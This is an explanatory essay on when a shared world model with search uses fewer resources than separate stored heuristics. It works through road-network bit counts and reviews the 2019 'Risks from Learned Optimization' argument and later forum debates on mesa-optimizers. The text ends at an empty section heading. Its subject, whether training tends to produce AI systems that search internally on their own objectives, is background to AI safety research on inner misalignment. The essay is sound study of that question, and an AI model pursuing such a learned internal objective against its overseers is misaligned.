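# One world model for many goals: when a shared model with search beats separate heuristics

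## Goals, world models, search and stored heuristics

An agent that has to pursue many goals in one environment can either store a separate rule of action for each goal, or store a single model of the environment that predicts what each action leads to and use it to work out what to do for whichever goal comes up. This choice is an old one in artificial intelligence. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) traces the case against stored models to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no stored picture of it. Other researchers have built agents that use explicit models to look ahead before acting. In AI safety, some researchers expect training on varied tasks to favour systems that search for good actions internally, whether or not anyone designed them to.

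Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards.

### A building and its errands

Suppose a delivery robot works in an office building. One morning someone tells it to take a parcel to the accounts office on the second floor. An hour later someone else asks it to fetch a box of toner from the basement storeroom. The errand changes during the day, but the building stays the same.

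A *state* describes everything about the situation at one moment that matters for what happens next, such as where the robot stands, what it carries and which floor the lift is on. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as going through a door or pressing a lift button. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next after an action. The transition function gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state s′ when the robot takes action a in state s. In a building where nothing ever goes wrong, one next state has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state.

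The *reward function* specifies the errand by assigning a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of these numbers. Suppose the robot loses one point for every step until the parcel is on the right desk, so the best policy is the shortest route. The *value function* gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. If the accounts office is six steps from the lobby, the lobby has a value of −6 under the best policy for the parcel errand. If the storeroom is three steps away, the lobby has a value of −3 under the best policy for the toner errand. A value function combines knowledge of the building with knowledge of the errand, so a new errand requires a new value function.

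*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) builds this split into its notation, where the next state depends on the state, the action and the environment, and the reward is labelled by task. Richens and colleagues describe the environment as a decision process with no reward function, which corresponds to the building alone, and add goals separately. The simplest goal is to reach a state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine through a set series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Here, *goal* covers all of these, from a room number to a whole reward function, as long as it can change while the building stays the same.

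### World models, search and heuristics

A *world model* is stored information that predicts what follows from each action in each state. Richens and colleagues define it as any approximation of the transition function whose error stays within a known bound, and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes the core idea in much the same way. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), finds no universally accepted definition and criticizes the use of the term for video generators that don't represent actions. It proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast future states given actions, from simulators, which produce realistic sensory data without necessarily allowing control. Some authors also use "world model" for a representation of the current state alone. A robot with only that representation would have a record of where it is but could not predict where the lift goes.

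In reinforcement learning, the term "world model" often also covers a reward predictor. A reward predictor is specific to one goal, so it cannot be counted as part of the shared model when adding up the resources needed.

*Search*, also called planning, means computing an action at run time by comparing the predicted results of alternatives against a goal. In the parcel example, with the robot in the lobby, the model predicts the state that each available action would produce, then the results of further actions from those states, and so on until some sequences end at the accounts office. The program picks the shortest sequence and carries out its first action. Many systems then discard the rest of the plan and search again from the new state, which limits the damage when a prediction is wrong. Engineers call this model predictive control. When the goal is a place to reach, Zhu writes the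 search as choosing the next few actions to minimise the distance between the predicted end point and the goal. The goal appears only in that distance, so the same model and procedure can run unchanged if the destination becomes the storeroom instead of the accounts office.

A *heuristic* is a stored rule that maps situations to actions without comparing predicted results at run time: in the lobby, take the lift; on the second-floor landing, turn left. The word does not imply that the rule is rough. A heuristic can be perfect for its errand, and someone may have used a great deal of search to find it. (Textbooks on search algorithms often use "heuristic" for an estimate of the distance still to go, which guides a search. That is a different thing.)

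Value functions are borderline cases of stored heuristics. To choose an action using a table of state values, the robot must also predict which state each action leads to. If the table scores every action in every state, the robot can choose without that prediction. Acting on such a table counts as a heuristic here, since training has already compared the actions for one particular errand.

A *goal-conditioned policy* takes both the situation and the goal as input and returns an action. Jeen (2025), in the doctoral thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as π(s, g) and gives a common training signal, a reward of 1 when the state equals the goal and 0 otherwise. Such a policy might amount to a set of separate heuristics, with the goal determining which one is used. It might reuse a good deal between errands, since the way to the lift is the same for every room on the second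 floor. Or it might be a network that carries out a search internally. It also accepts only the kinds of goal that training covered, so a policy for destinations has no input for "keep away from the floor polisher". Jeen considers the main drawback of goal-reaching methods to be that they offer no principled way to improve on tasks of other kinds.

Whether a system searches therefore depends on how it works internally. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The paper draws the same distinction between plants, which carry out heuristics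 that evolution selected in advance, and human brains, which also search. Searching lets people do things that are new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. When training produces a network that itself searches for actions that score well on an internal objective, this is called *learned optimization*, and the network is a *mesa-optimizer*.

*Model-based* methods use a learned world model to choose actions or to train a policy, while *model-free* methods learn a policy or value function without one. This distinction differs from the one between search and stored heuristics, because a model-based method need not search when it acts. Zhu describes methods that train a policy on experience that the learned model generates. The finished policy can choose actions directly, so the robot could still find the accounts office if the engineers deleted the model after training.

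### Three ways in which tasks can differ

"Many tasks" can mean many goals, many starting situations or many environments, and the case for a shared model is stronger for some of these than for others. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes all three using the contextual Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transitions and rewards. The contextual version adds a context, a variable that stays fixed within an episode but may change between episodes. The context can alter the reward function, the starting state, the transition function or what the agent observes. For a self-driving car, a different journey changes the reward, a different location changes the starting state, a different road surface changes the transitions, and different weather or light changes the observations.

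A new errand changes the delivery robot's goal, and an errand that begins in the canteen changes its starting point. Neither changes the doors or the lift, so the robot can use the same world model without altering it. Stored rules don't always work after such changes. A list of moves that begins in the lobby is useless from the canteen, while a rule that covers every room still works from a new starting point but not for a new destination.

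Now suppose the firm sends the robot to another building. The old model is wrong about the doors and the lift, so the robot can reuse only its search algorithm and its method for learning a floor plan by moving about. Jeen makes the same distinction with a thermostat. If a controller trained to hold a building at 22°C is then asked for 18°C, only the goal has changed, and Jeen calls this problem task generalisation. Dynamics generalisation is the problem of keeping the same goal under different physics, as when a controller trained to hold 22°C in a residential building has to do so in an office block.

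The boundary is less sharp than the thermostat example suggests, because it depends on what the state includes. *Explore-Go* (2024) points out that in several environments from Procgen and Minigrid, two popular benchmarks for generalisation, the tasks differ only in their starting state. By the same reasoning, if the robot's state includes the whole floor plan, then a new building is just a new starting state, and a model that takes floor plans as input can make predictions in both buildings. Researchers have built such models. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave their model an overhead view of a maze and tested it on mazes with the walls in new places. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) treats changes in gravity or friction as contexts, keeps the reward fixed, and tests on contexts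 that were absent from training. In such cases, whatever is true of all the buildings carries over along with the procedure. But a model of buildings in general has to capture more than a map of one building does, and the argument from many goals is clearest when the building stays the same.

Even in one building, tasks can share a model only under certain conditions. Zhu leaves the task out of the data for learning transitions, assuming that an action's effects do not depend on the task. That assumption is safe for parcels and toner. A learned model also depends on the coverage of its training data, and Jeen warns that learned simulators can be "pathologically incorrect" outside it. The robot's first errand to a wing it has never entered will need new data, however well the model works elsewhere.

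### Three kinds of cost

Whether a shared model is cheaper depends on what one counts, and arguments on this subject easily slide from one count to another.

Stored rules and world models both require storage, data to learn from, and computation at run time. Storage is measured by *description length*, the number of bits needed to write the rules or the model down in a given code. Data can be measured in observed transitions. Run-time computation is the work needed for each decision. With four actions available at every step, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 six-step sequences from the lobby. Many of these lead to the same rooms, so a search that keeps a list of the rooms already reached needs far fewer predictions, but it still has to make a good number of them before the robot moves. A stored rule needs a single look-up.

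For each of these, the *fixed cost* is the amount the agent needs once, however many goals it serves, and the *per-goal cost* is the amount each further goal adds. The *break-even number* is the number of goals above which the shared world model with search needs less in total than separate heuristics. This number can differ between bits and data. Run-time computation may have no break-even number, because the robot has to search again on every errand.

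So a method can use less of one resource and more of another. Sobal and colleagues compared planning with a learned model against model-free methods in simple simulated rooms and mazes. Planning did better when data were scarce, but it took about 100 times as long to run. Where speed matters, they suggest training a policy on the planner's choices. This saves time at each decision, but it requires more training and means storing the policy as well as the model.

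How much data an agent needs is also a separate question from what it stores. Jeen describes hindsight experience replay, which takes a recorded journey, treats the place where it ended as the goal, and trains a goal-conditioned policy on the result. A journey that ended in the canteen by accident can then help train the policy to reach the canteen. One log of journeys can thus serve many errands without a world model. Conversely, a robot that comes with a complete floor plan needs no data about the layout, but its makers may still prefer to store a route for every room, because looking up a route is faster than searching for one.

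The claim under test is that one shared world model with search needs fewer resources than separate heuristics once an agent has enough goals in the same environment, because the same model can be used for every goal. If training favours solutions that need fewer resources, training on varied goals should tend to produce systems that search internally.

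## A road map with many destinations: counting the bits

Storage is the easiest of the three resources to count exactly. Suppose an agent has to serve K goals in one environment, and write L(x) for the description length of x in bits. The shared design stores the world model and the search program once, plus a specification of g bits for each goal. Its total is

L(model) + L(search) + K × g.

Separate heuristics cost h bits each, or K × h together. The shared design is smaller when

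L(model) + L(search) + K × g < K × h.

If h is larger than g, this rearranges to

K > (L(model) + L(search)) / (h − g).

The right-hand side is the break-even number of goals. Sharing a model saves h − g bits per goal, and at break-even the total savings equal the fixed size of the model and the search program. If h is no larger than g, there are no savings, and the separate heuristics stay smaller for any number of goals.

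The bit count should include the search program as well as the model. One commenter on *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, an online essay about learned optimization, makes the similar point that the whole optimizer has to be short, not just its goal.

### Ten thousand junctions

Suppose a city has 10,000 junctions with four roads out of each. A goal is a junction that a driver must reach from anywhere in the city, passing as few other junctions as possible. The heuristic for one goal is a table that gives the right road at every junction. Recording one road out of four takes 2 bits, so the table takes 20,000 bits.

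For each junction, the map lists the four junctions its roads lead to. This makes it a world model, because it predicts where every turn leads. Naming one of the 10,000 junctions takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, so the map's 40,000 entries take about 531,500 bits.

Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest routes, can do the searching. It gives the driver's own junction a distance of zero. Then it repeatedly takes the nearest junction it has not yet dealt with, looks along the roads out of it, and notes any neighbour that it can now reach by a shorter route. It stops when it gets to the target. Assume that the program takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. The break-even number is then

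(531,500 + 10,000) / (20,000 − 13.3) ≈ 27.1.

With 27 destinations, the tables are still slightly smaller than the shared design, at 540,000 bits against about 541,900. With 28, the tables take 560,000 bits and the shared design is smaller. For all 10,000 destinations, the tables take 200 million bits and the shared design about 674,400, a ratio of roughly 300. The guess about the search program's length hardly matters, because a program ten times as long would move break-even only to 32 destinations.

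The example road map is about the size of a real city's. *BeWater* (2026), a study of street networks, counts 12,485 crossings and 20,939 street segments in Seattle. By the same method, Seattle's neighbour lists would take about 570,000 bits.

*Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) compared methods on the roads of Western Europe, with 18 million junctions. Dijkstra's algorithm and its map needed 0.4 GiB of memory (1 GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes). A table of travel times between all pairs of junctions would need about 1.2 million GiB. Each destination's share of that table is about 0.067 GiB, so the table becomes larger than the map after about six destinations. If the table stored two-bit turns instead of travel times, this would happen after roughly 100 destinations.

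The search was far slower, however, taking 2.2 seconds per query against an estimated 0.06 microseconds for a look-up. Methods in between offer a much better trade-off between speed and memory. Contraction hierarchies, which add shortcuts to the map in advance, answered queries in 110 microseconds and still needed about 0.4 GiB.

### Overlapping tables and cheaper maps

So far the count has stored every table in full, but tables for nearby destinations share many entries. Drivers in the north of the city who are heading for two neighbouring streets in the south take the same turns nearly all the way. Suppose each further table differs from the first in 20% of its entries. The agent can store the first table in full and only a list of corrections for each later one. Specifying which 2,000 of the 10,000 entries change takes about 7,220 bits. Specifying which of the three other roads replaces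 the original takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per change, or 3,170 bits for all of them. Each further table therefore takes about 10,400 bits, and break-even moves from 28 to 52. Tables for destinations on opposite sides of the city would differ in far more than 20% of entries, so this variant underestimates the bits the tables need.

The map can also be stored in fewer bits. The neighbour list records each two-way road twice, and it doesn't use the fact that roads rarely cross without a junction. A network is *planar* if one can draw it on a flat sheet with no such crossings. *Fast and Compact Planar Embeddings* (2016) describes a code for planar networks that takes 4 bits per road, or about 3.8 if no road loops back to its own junction.

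That code numbers the junctions in its own order. If people ask for destinations by fixed names, the agent also needs a directory, and recording an arbitrary order of 10,000 names takes about 118,500 bits. This brings the total for n junctions close to 1.5 n log₂ n bits, the leading term that *A Fast General Methodology for Information-Theoretically Optimal Encodings of Graphs* gives for labeled planar networks. A map for finding the fastest routes also has to include a travel time for each road.

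| Map | Bits for the map | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours per junction | 531,500 | 28 |
| The same, with a ten-bit travel time for each entry | 931,500 | 48 |
| Planar code with its own junction numbers | 80,000 | 5 |
| Planar code with a directory of fixed names | 198,500 | 11 |

The planar figures are somewhat too low for real cities, which have bridges and tunnels. According to *A review of the structure of street networks* (2024), only 20% of the drivable networks of 50 world cities are strictly planar, though most come close.

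### Regular cities, few destinations and closed roads

If a city's 10,000 junctions form a perfect grid of 100 streets and 100 avenues, and each junction is named by its street and avenue, the driver needs neither a map nor tables. The rule "move toward the target", first along one axis and then along the other, works from every junction to every destination. This rule is a goal-conditioned policy that might fit into a few hundred bits, and it compares no alternatives. Tables for every destination would still take 200 million bits written out in full, but showing that a map takes fewer bits would prove little when a rule much shorter than the tables exists.

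Buhrman, Hoepman and Vitányi, in *Space-Efficient Routing Tables for Almost All Networks and the Incompressibility Method*, give a similar case from computer networks. In a binary n-cube, each machine has an n-bit name and a link to every machine whose name differs from its own in one bit. Each machine forwards a message to a neighbor whose name matches the destination's in one more bit, until the message arrives.

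So a map is justified only if there are many destinations and the layout is too irregular for a short rule to cover. In *Networks and Cities*, Rosvall, Trusina and colleagues measured this irregularity as the number of bits of directions a newcomer needs to get from one street to another, counting travel along a single street as free. A perfect grid with 200 streets needs about 6.6 bits. A city of that size in which every street branches off a larger one needs about 15 bits. Manhattan was easier to navigate than Umeå, a Swedish city with a street network of similar size, but harder than a perfect grid.

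An agent with few destinations can also leave out every road that isn't on a best route to any of them. With a single destination, it keeps only one outgoing road per junction, so the partial map is just the table of turns and needs no search. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves more generally that a model used for planning only has to produce the same value updates as the real environment for the policies and value functions under consideration. As that set grows, fewer models qualify, until only a perfect model of the environment remains. The model's "fixed" size therefore grows with the first few goals before it levels off.

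When a road out of a junction closes, one entry in the map changes, or two if traffic ran both ways. On average, each road out of a junction is the right turn for a quarter of all destinations, so about 2,500 of the 10,000 tables now have a wrong entry there. Entries for junctions further back may also need correcting. Bast and colleagues describe the same difficulty for routing systems that compute data in advance. Rebuilding everything takes a lot of computation, and repairing a contraction hierarchy requires tracking which shortcuts depend on which others.

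A table can guard against closures by listing every road that begins a shortest route to each destination. Buhrman and colleagues show that for almost all networks this raises total storage from the order of n² bits to about n³/4, but most of those networks are very dense. With four roads per junction, listing them all takes four bits per entry instead of two, and it helps only where two routes are equally short.

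### What it takes to name a goal

A destination takes only 13.3 bits to specify because every junction on the map is already numbered. If someone asks for the nearest pharmacy and the map does not mark pharmacies, the request has to include their locations, which take about 450 bits if there are 50 of them. A request for any junction with a view of the cathedral might need one bit for every junction in the city, or 10,000 bits. At that size, the break-even point rises to 55 goals. If a goal is an arbitrary reward function, with an eight-bit reward at each junction, g is 80,000 bits. A table of the best turns for that goal still takes only 20,000 bits, so the shared design never becomes smaller than separate tables.

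Adding pharmacies to the map moves the 450 bits into the fixed cost, and later requests that mention pharmacies need only a few bits. A world model keeps g small only to the extent that it already has names for the things people ask for. Storage can also be hidden in the names. Buhrman and colleagues consider networks whose designers may give each machine a long name containing routing information, so they add the length of the names to the total.

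### The tables taken together

The tables have been an easy opponent so far, because at most they borrowed from the first table. Suppose instead that one may use the best possible code for all of them at once. The *Kolmogorov complexity* C(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. Let T₁ to T_K be the K tables. One way to print them is to take the map, the search program and the list of goals, and run the search from every junction to every goal. Therefore

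C(T₁, …, T_K) ≤ L(model) + L(search) + K × g + c,

where c is a small constant that covers the loop and a rule for breaking ties. This is a case of a general inequality that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) state in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*: applying a program to some data cannot produce an output much more complex than the data and the program together.

Together, then, the tables can never need many more bits than the map, the search program and the goals. All 10,000 fit into about 674,400 bits, an average of 67 bits per table. The break-even formula compares the map with tables encoded without using most of what they share. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the chain rule behind this, which says that, up to a small error, describing two objects together takes C(x) bits for the first and C(y | x) bits for the second, where C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program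 that prints y given x. The correct count for a further table is therefore the number of bits it needs given all the earlier ones, and the 10,400-bit list of corrections is a crude upper limit on that number.

Engineers already compress routes this way. *PRESS* (2014) stores a vehicle's journey by replacing each stretch that follows a shortest path with the two road segments at its ends. The road network and the shortest-path data are enough to restore the rest. Because PRESS computes those shortest paths in advance, it gives up some of the possible savings.

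The saving also disappears if the tables have to be stored in different places. If a signpost at each junction lists the right road for every destination, each signpost takes 20,000 bits, while one that computed routes by search would need the whole map. Buhrman and colleagues report a proof by Gavoille and Pérennès that for some networks such signposts need on the order of n² log d bits in total, as much as plain tables, where d is the largest number of roads at any junction. A single program could still print all the signposts from one map.

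A short joint description may be useless to an agent that has to act quickly. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs decision problems from 3-SAT, a standard hard puzzle in logic. A very shallow circuit can compute what each action does, but computing the best action is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always works. A heuristic that has to answer quickly may need to be enormous for even one goal, so the shared map can break even at K = 1. Without a time limit, the map, search program and goal would together be a short description of the policy.

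A learner therefore has to find the shared description, and Finzi and colleagues prove that it sometimes cannot. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a short program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. The program and seed fully describe the string, but it looks almost completely random to any observer with a realistic amount of computing time. The shared structure in road tables is much easier to see because the tables visibly overlap, but a learner still has to work out the map from those overlaps.

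Some AI safety researchers expect training to favour short descriptions, and others have looked for a map inside a network trained on real taxi routes. Simpler experiments have tested the bit-counting argument more directly. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on mixtures of 4 to 4,096 tasks. In one setting, each task was an urn with a different mix of balls, and the network had to predict the next ball from those drawn so far. It could memorize every urn and work out which one the balls came from, or it could base its prediction on counts of the balls already drawn. Memorizing takes more bits with each added urn, while the counting rule stays the same size however many urns there are.

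The researchers estimated the size of each strategy by compressing its code and data. They then weighed size against accuracy on the training tasks, in a formula with three fitted parameters:

log-odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α) × (accuracy advantage) − (size penalty).

Here N is the number of training steps, γ and α are two of the three parameters, and the third sets how steeply the penalty grows with size. The formula predicted the networks' outputs closely, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. Networks switched from memorizing to counting as the number of urns grew. At intermediate numbers, networks went back to memorizing after long training, because it fitted the training urns better. Wider networks also memorized more.

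Counting balls involves neither a world model nor search, so these results support only the general point that a solution with a fixed number of bits can win as the number of tasks grows. The road example differs in the map's favour, because the tables and the map give equally good routes and the tables therefore have no accuracy advantage. If the formula carried over, longer training would not lead back to the tables.

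Size may not be what causes the switch, however. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, trained a small transformer to label items when the same item, with its label, also appeared earlier in the input. The network could memorize the labels or learn to look them up in the input. It memorized when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items and learned the look-up when there were far more. One part of the network memorized while another learned the look-up. Memorizing slowed down as the number of items grew, so beyond a certain number the network learned the look-up first, even though it still had the capacity to memorize. Nguyen and Reddy add that capacity can be the limit in other architectures. If learning speed determines the switch, a network that learns turns faster than it learns the map could keep using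 separate tables well beyond 28 destinations.

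## The 2019 argument that diverse tasks favour learned search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons to expect that training on varied tasks will produce systems that search. First, a limited amount of training must be spread over many tasks. Second, a search program can be a short description of a complicated policy. These arguments rest on different assumptions, and neither accounts for the resources needed to learn a world model.

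### Stretching a fixed amount of training

The paper measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. (These are bits of selection, whereas the road-map count was in bits of storage.) Training can use its bits to pick a finely tuned policy or to produce a system that chooses among actions itself at run time.

Suppose an environment comes in N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Let P be the total optimization that training applies, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Let p be the optimization that the trained system applies to the instance in front of it. Finally, let f(p) be the part of P that it takes to produce a system capable of p bits of search. The remainder, P − f(p), goes into tuning, and the N instances have to share it. They don't have to share the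 search, because the system runs it afresh each time. So each instance gets

(P − f(p)) / N + p

bits in total. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training picks the p that makes this largest, subject to f(p) ≤ P. The derivative with respect to p is

1 − f′(p) / N,

which is positive when N > f′(p). Here f′(p) is the training cost of one more bit of search. That extra bit takes f′(p)/N bits of tuning away from each instance and gives one bit back, so it pays once there are more than f′(p) instances.

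If f(p) = p/10 and P = 1,000, then with 5 instances, tuning alone gives each instance 200 bits and search alone gives each 100. The two are equal at 10 instances. With 100 instances, tuning gives each 10 bits, while search still gives each 100. Because f is linear, the best choice switches from all tuning to all search at N = 10.

Under more realistic assumptions, the best plan combines search and tuning. According to a footnote in the paper, limited computing power puts a ceiling on p. If the ceiling is 40 bits and there are 100 instances, the best plan puts 400 bits of training into search and the other 600 into tuning, for a total of 46 bits per instance. Or suppose each further bit of search takes more training than the last, with f(p) = 0.1p². Then f′(p) = 0.2p, and with 10 instances the best p is 50. That takes 250 bits of training and leaves 75 bits of tuning for each instance, for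 a total of 125 bits per instance, compared with 100 from search or tuning alone.

The derivative only measures the effect of small changes, so it leaves out any fixed amount of training that search needs before it works. Suppose search needs 500 bits of training before it does anything useful, so that f(p) = 500 + 10p for any p above zero. The whole budget now produces 50 bits of search, which beats tuning only above 20 instances. In general, search that takes f(p) bits of training beats pure tuning when N > f(p)/p. This is the same break-even formula as for storage, with training effort in place of stored bits.

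The argument depends heavily on how one counts N, which the paper admits is "somewhat vague". A hundred mazes might fall into five families, with one rule that solves every maze in a family. N is then 5 for the purpose of tuning, and if each bit of search takes 10 bits of training, tuning is the better use of that training. Tables of turns for neighbouring streets overlap in the same way.

### When the cost of search stays fixed

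Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. For a shared world model, its most important simplification is that f(p) doesn't grow with N. They justify this by arguing that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment, although they concede that f(p) "won't be completely independent" of the number of instances.

That assumption is reasonable for the search algorithm, since Dijkstra's algorithm is the same program in Seattle and in Umeå. But a search also needs predictions, and if the system has to learn its world model, f(p) should include that training too. The assumption still holds when all the instances are errands in one building, because the model then adds a constant, or close to one once the first few errands have covered most of the building.

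The argument fails if every instance is a different building and training has to teach a separate model of each. If each model takes 5 bits of training, then f(p) = 10p + 5N. With P = 1,000, training can produce at most 100 − N/2 bits of search, compared with 1,000/N bits from tuning. Search does better only with 11 to 189 instances, and at 200 the models use up all 1,000 bits. If each model takes 30 bits, search never does better than tuning.

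Even with many buildings, f(p) stays nearly flat if the input shows the building or if the system learns each building at run time. In the second case, the robot has to explore before it can plan.

### A maze that comes with the input

The compression argument assumes that training tends to favour simpler solutions. A good policy may be very complicated when written out case by case. A search program that computes the same actions can be much shorter, so a preference for short descriptions would favour it. Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be greatest where tasks differ in detail but share their high-level structure. Chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, but one strategy, tree search guided by learned evaluations, plays well in all three games. Random noise has no shared structure that a classifier trained on it could compress.

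The simplest example in the 2019 argument has only one task. A learned algorithm receives a maze and must output a path from start to finish. If the maze is long and complicated, a list of every turn takes many bits, while a general path-finding program is fairly short. Training that favours short programs might therefore find a program that solves all mazes, even if the training data contained only one maze. Suppose the search program takes 10,000 bits, as in the road-map count, and each junction offers three ways on. Each turn then takes about 1.58 bits, so the list is longer than the program once the route passes about 6,300 junctions.

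So search breaks even at a single task here, compared with 28 destinations for the road map, because the maze is part of the input. The program reads the walls from the input and uses no bits to store a world model, beyond a rule for interpreting what it reads.

The result reverses when the maze is not part of the input. A maze of 100 by 100 cells has 19,800 places where an interior wall could stand, so recording the walls at one bit each takes 19,800 bits. A route that never revisits a cell makes at most 9,999 moves, which take about 15,850 bits to record as turns. For one route, the stored maze is therefore bigger than the list of turns, even without the search program. A maze generated by a short rule would be an exception. Chess is closer to the case that favours search, since the board is in the input and the rules are short. A delivery robot that sees only the corridor ahead has to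 store the building's layout, which is justified only if it has enough errands to run.

### Search that can take any goal

In August 2022, users of the online forum LessWrong debated the compression argument, including what counts as search. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher posting as johnswentworth (2022), suggested that many sceptics were picturing a system that generates complete plans and discards the bad ones. People planning a grocery trip around a full calendar instead find a free slot first and then pick a shop near wherever they will be.

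Wentworth calls a process *general-purpose search* if it takes in a goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it. Such a process is retargetable, meaning that changing the input gives it a new goal. Retargetability also helps within a single task. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route planner can look for a route to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different endpoint. One procedure that accepts any endpoint can handle the main goal and all the subgoals, and it takes less space than a separate procedure for each.

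Efficient search also needs guides to where to look, which Wentworth calls heuristics in the textbook sense. If every goal needed its own heuristics, they would cancel the benefit of sharing a model. Wentworth argues that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is a decent guide for nearly any road trip, as is finding a free slot first for nearly anything a busy person plans. This is because the same few constraints, such as time, money and physical law, limit most plans in a given environment.

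General methods can also produce such guides. One is to ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use its solution to direct the search on the full problem. In a maze, for instance, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, so the search can first try the openings from which that line is shortest.

In the road-map example, storing two ten-bit coordinates for each of the 10,000 junctions would let the search use straight-line distance. The coordinates add 200,000 bits to the fixed storage and none per destination, which raises the break-even point from 28 destinations to 38. That seems a modest increase for a faster search.

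However, the definition is too broad to distinguish search from stored rules. The grid-city rule "move toward the target" qualifies as general-purpose search, even though it compares no alternatives. Oliver Sourbut, a commenter on the post, raised a similar worry about matrix inversion, which solves a whole class of fitting problems by direct calculation. Wentworth's argument is good evidence that compact systems will be retargetable. Whether they also compare predicted results depends on whether the environment is regular enough for a short direct rule to work.

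Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, added a point that Wentworth agreed was missing. Agents in the real world often meet situations unlike any they have met before, so they cannot have memorized a good response, however much storage they have. If failure is fatal, this selects directly for generality, even without a preference for short descriptions. Ruthenis noted that machine learning already does something similar when it doesn't repeat training examples, and suspected that human intelligence came from a stronger version, selection for coping with entirely new environments. This argument counts against stored responses, but it doesn't rule out short rules that generalize, such as the one for the grid city.

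### Does gradient descent favour short descriptions?

Ivan Vendrov had attacked the compression argument a little earlier, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, on the grounds that description length ignores computing time. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, which is too slow for practical use. Programmers like short programs because these save their own time. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that reduces its error, and it works under other limits. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 serial steps and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation that network uses for search is unavailable for a better direct policy, so it may do best with a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

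Vendrov allowed that a preference for simplicity could favour search in randomized mazes, where heuristics have little advantage because there are few regularities to exploit. Vendrov also acknowledged that evolution faced strong pressure for short descriptions, because a genome has to specify a whole brain. Hubinger and colleagues had made the same observation about DNA and added that deep learning sets the individual weights directly, without having to encode them in a shorter description.

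"Risks from Learned Optimization" also anticipated much of the point about computing time. It argued that training that penalizes run time should favour heuristics worked out in advance over search at run time. It also offered a speculative conjecture that the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. Memory that lasts from one step to the next would weaken the penalty, since the network could then spread a long computation over many steps.

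Wentworth's post partly changed Vendrov's mind. Vendrov thought general methods for producing guides were a strong reason to expect something like A*, a classic path-finding algorithm that uses them. Vendrov found the reuse of one procedure on subgoals an even stronger reason, but only for recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can call the same procedure again. Vendrov still thought the compression argument was wrong for current methods. In Vendrov's view, networks generalize because weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each training step, leads to small weights, and having small weights is not the same as being a short program.

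On the other side, Wentworth argued that a policy which needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it fills more of the space of possible settings and training is more likely to find it. If each parameter that matters has to be right to one part in 1,024, a policy that constrains one fewer parameter fills 1,024 times as much of the space, and one that constrains 100 fewer fills 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much.

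Vendrov replied that if this were true, one should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to a tenth or a hundredth of its parameters. In practice, Vendrov said, performance drops sharply once a model is shrunk by more than a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, didn't think the inference followed. An optimum that is flat in half of all directions is already very broad, yet it would let the model shrink only by a factor of two. A flat direction may also be a combination of many parameters, so that no single parameter is safe to delete.

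Bushnaq also gave a mathematical argument that an optimum is broader when the network computes fewer and smaller independent features. Bushnaq thought this sounded like a measure of complexity, though not necessarily of description length. Vendrov said that a rough equivalence between small weights and short programs would be a crux. Bushnaq has the stronger case on the narrower question of whether the shrinking test refutes the volume argument. But the compression argument depends on program length, which is quite different from a count of features.

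Even a solution with a large volume can be hard to reach. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so Hubinger and colleagues require a path of solutions along which performance improves nearly all the way. A search algorithm may not help at all until a large part of it is in place. This is another form of the start-up cost from the toy model, and more training may not overcome it if no intermediate step improves performance.

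### Results from 2025 and 2026

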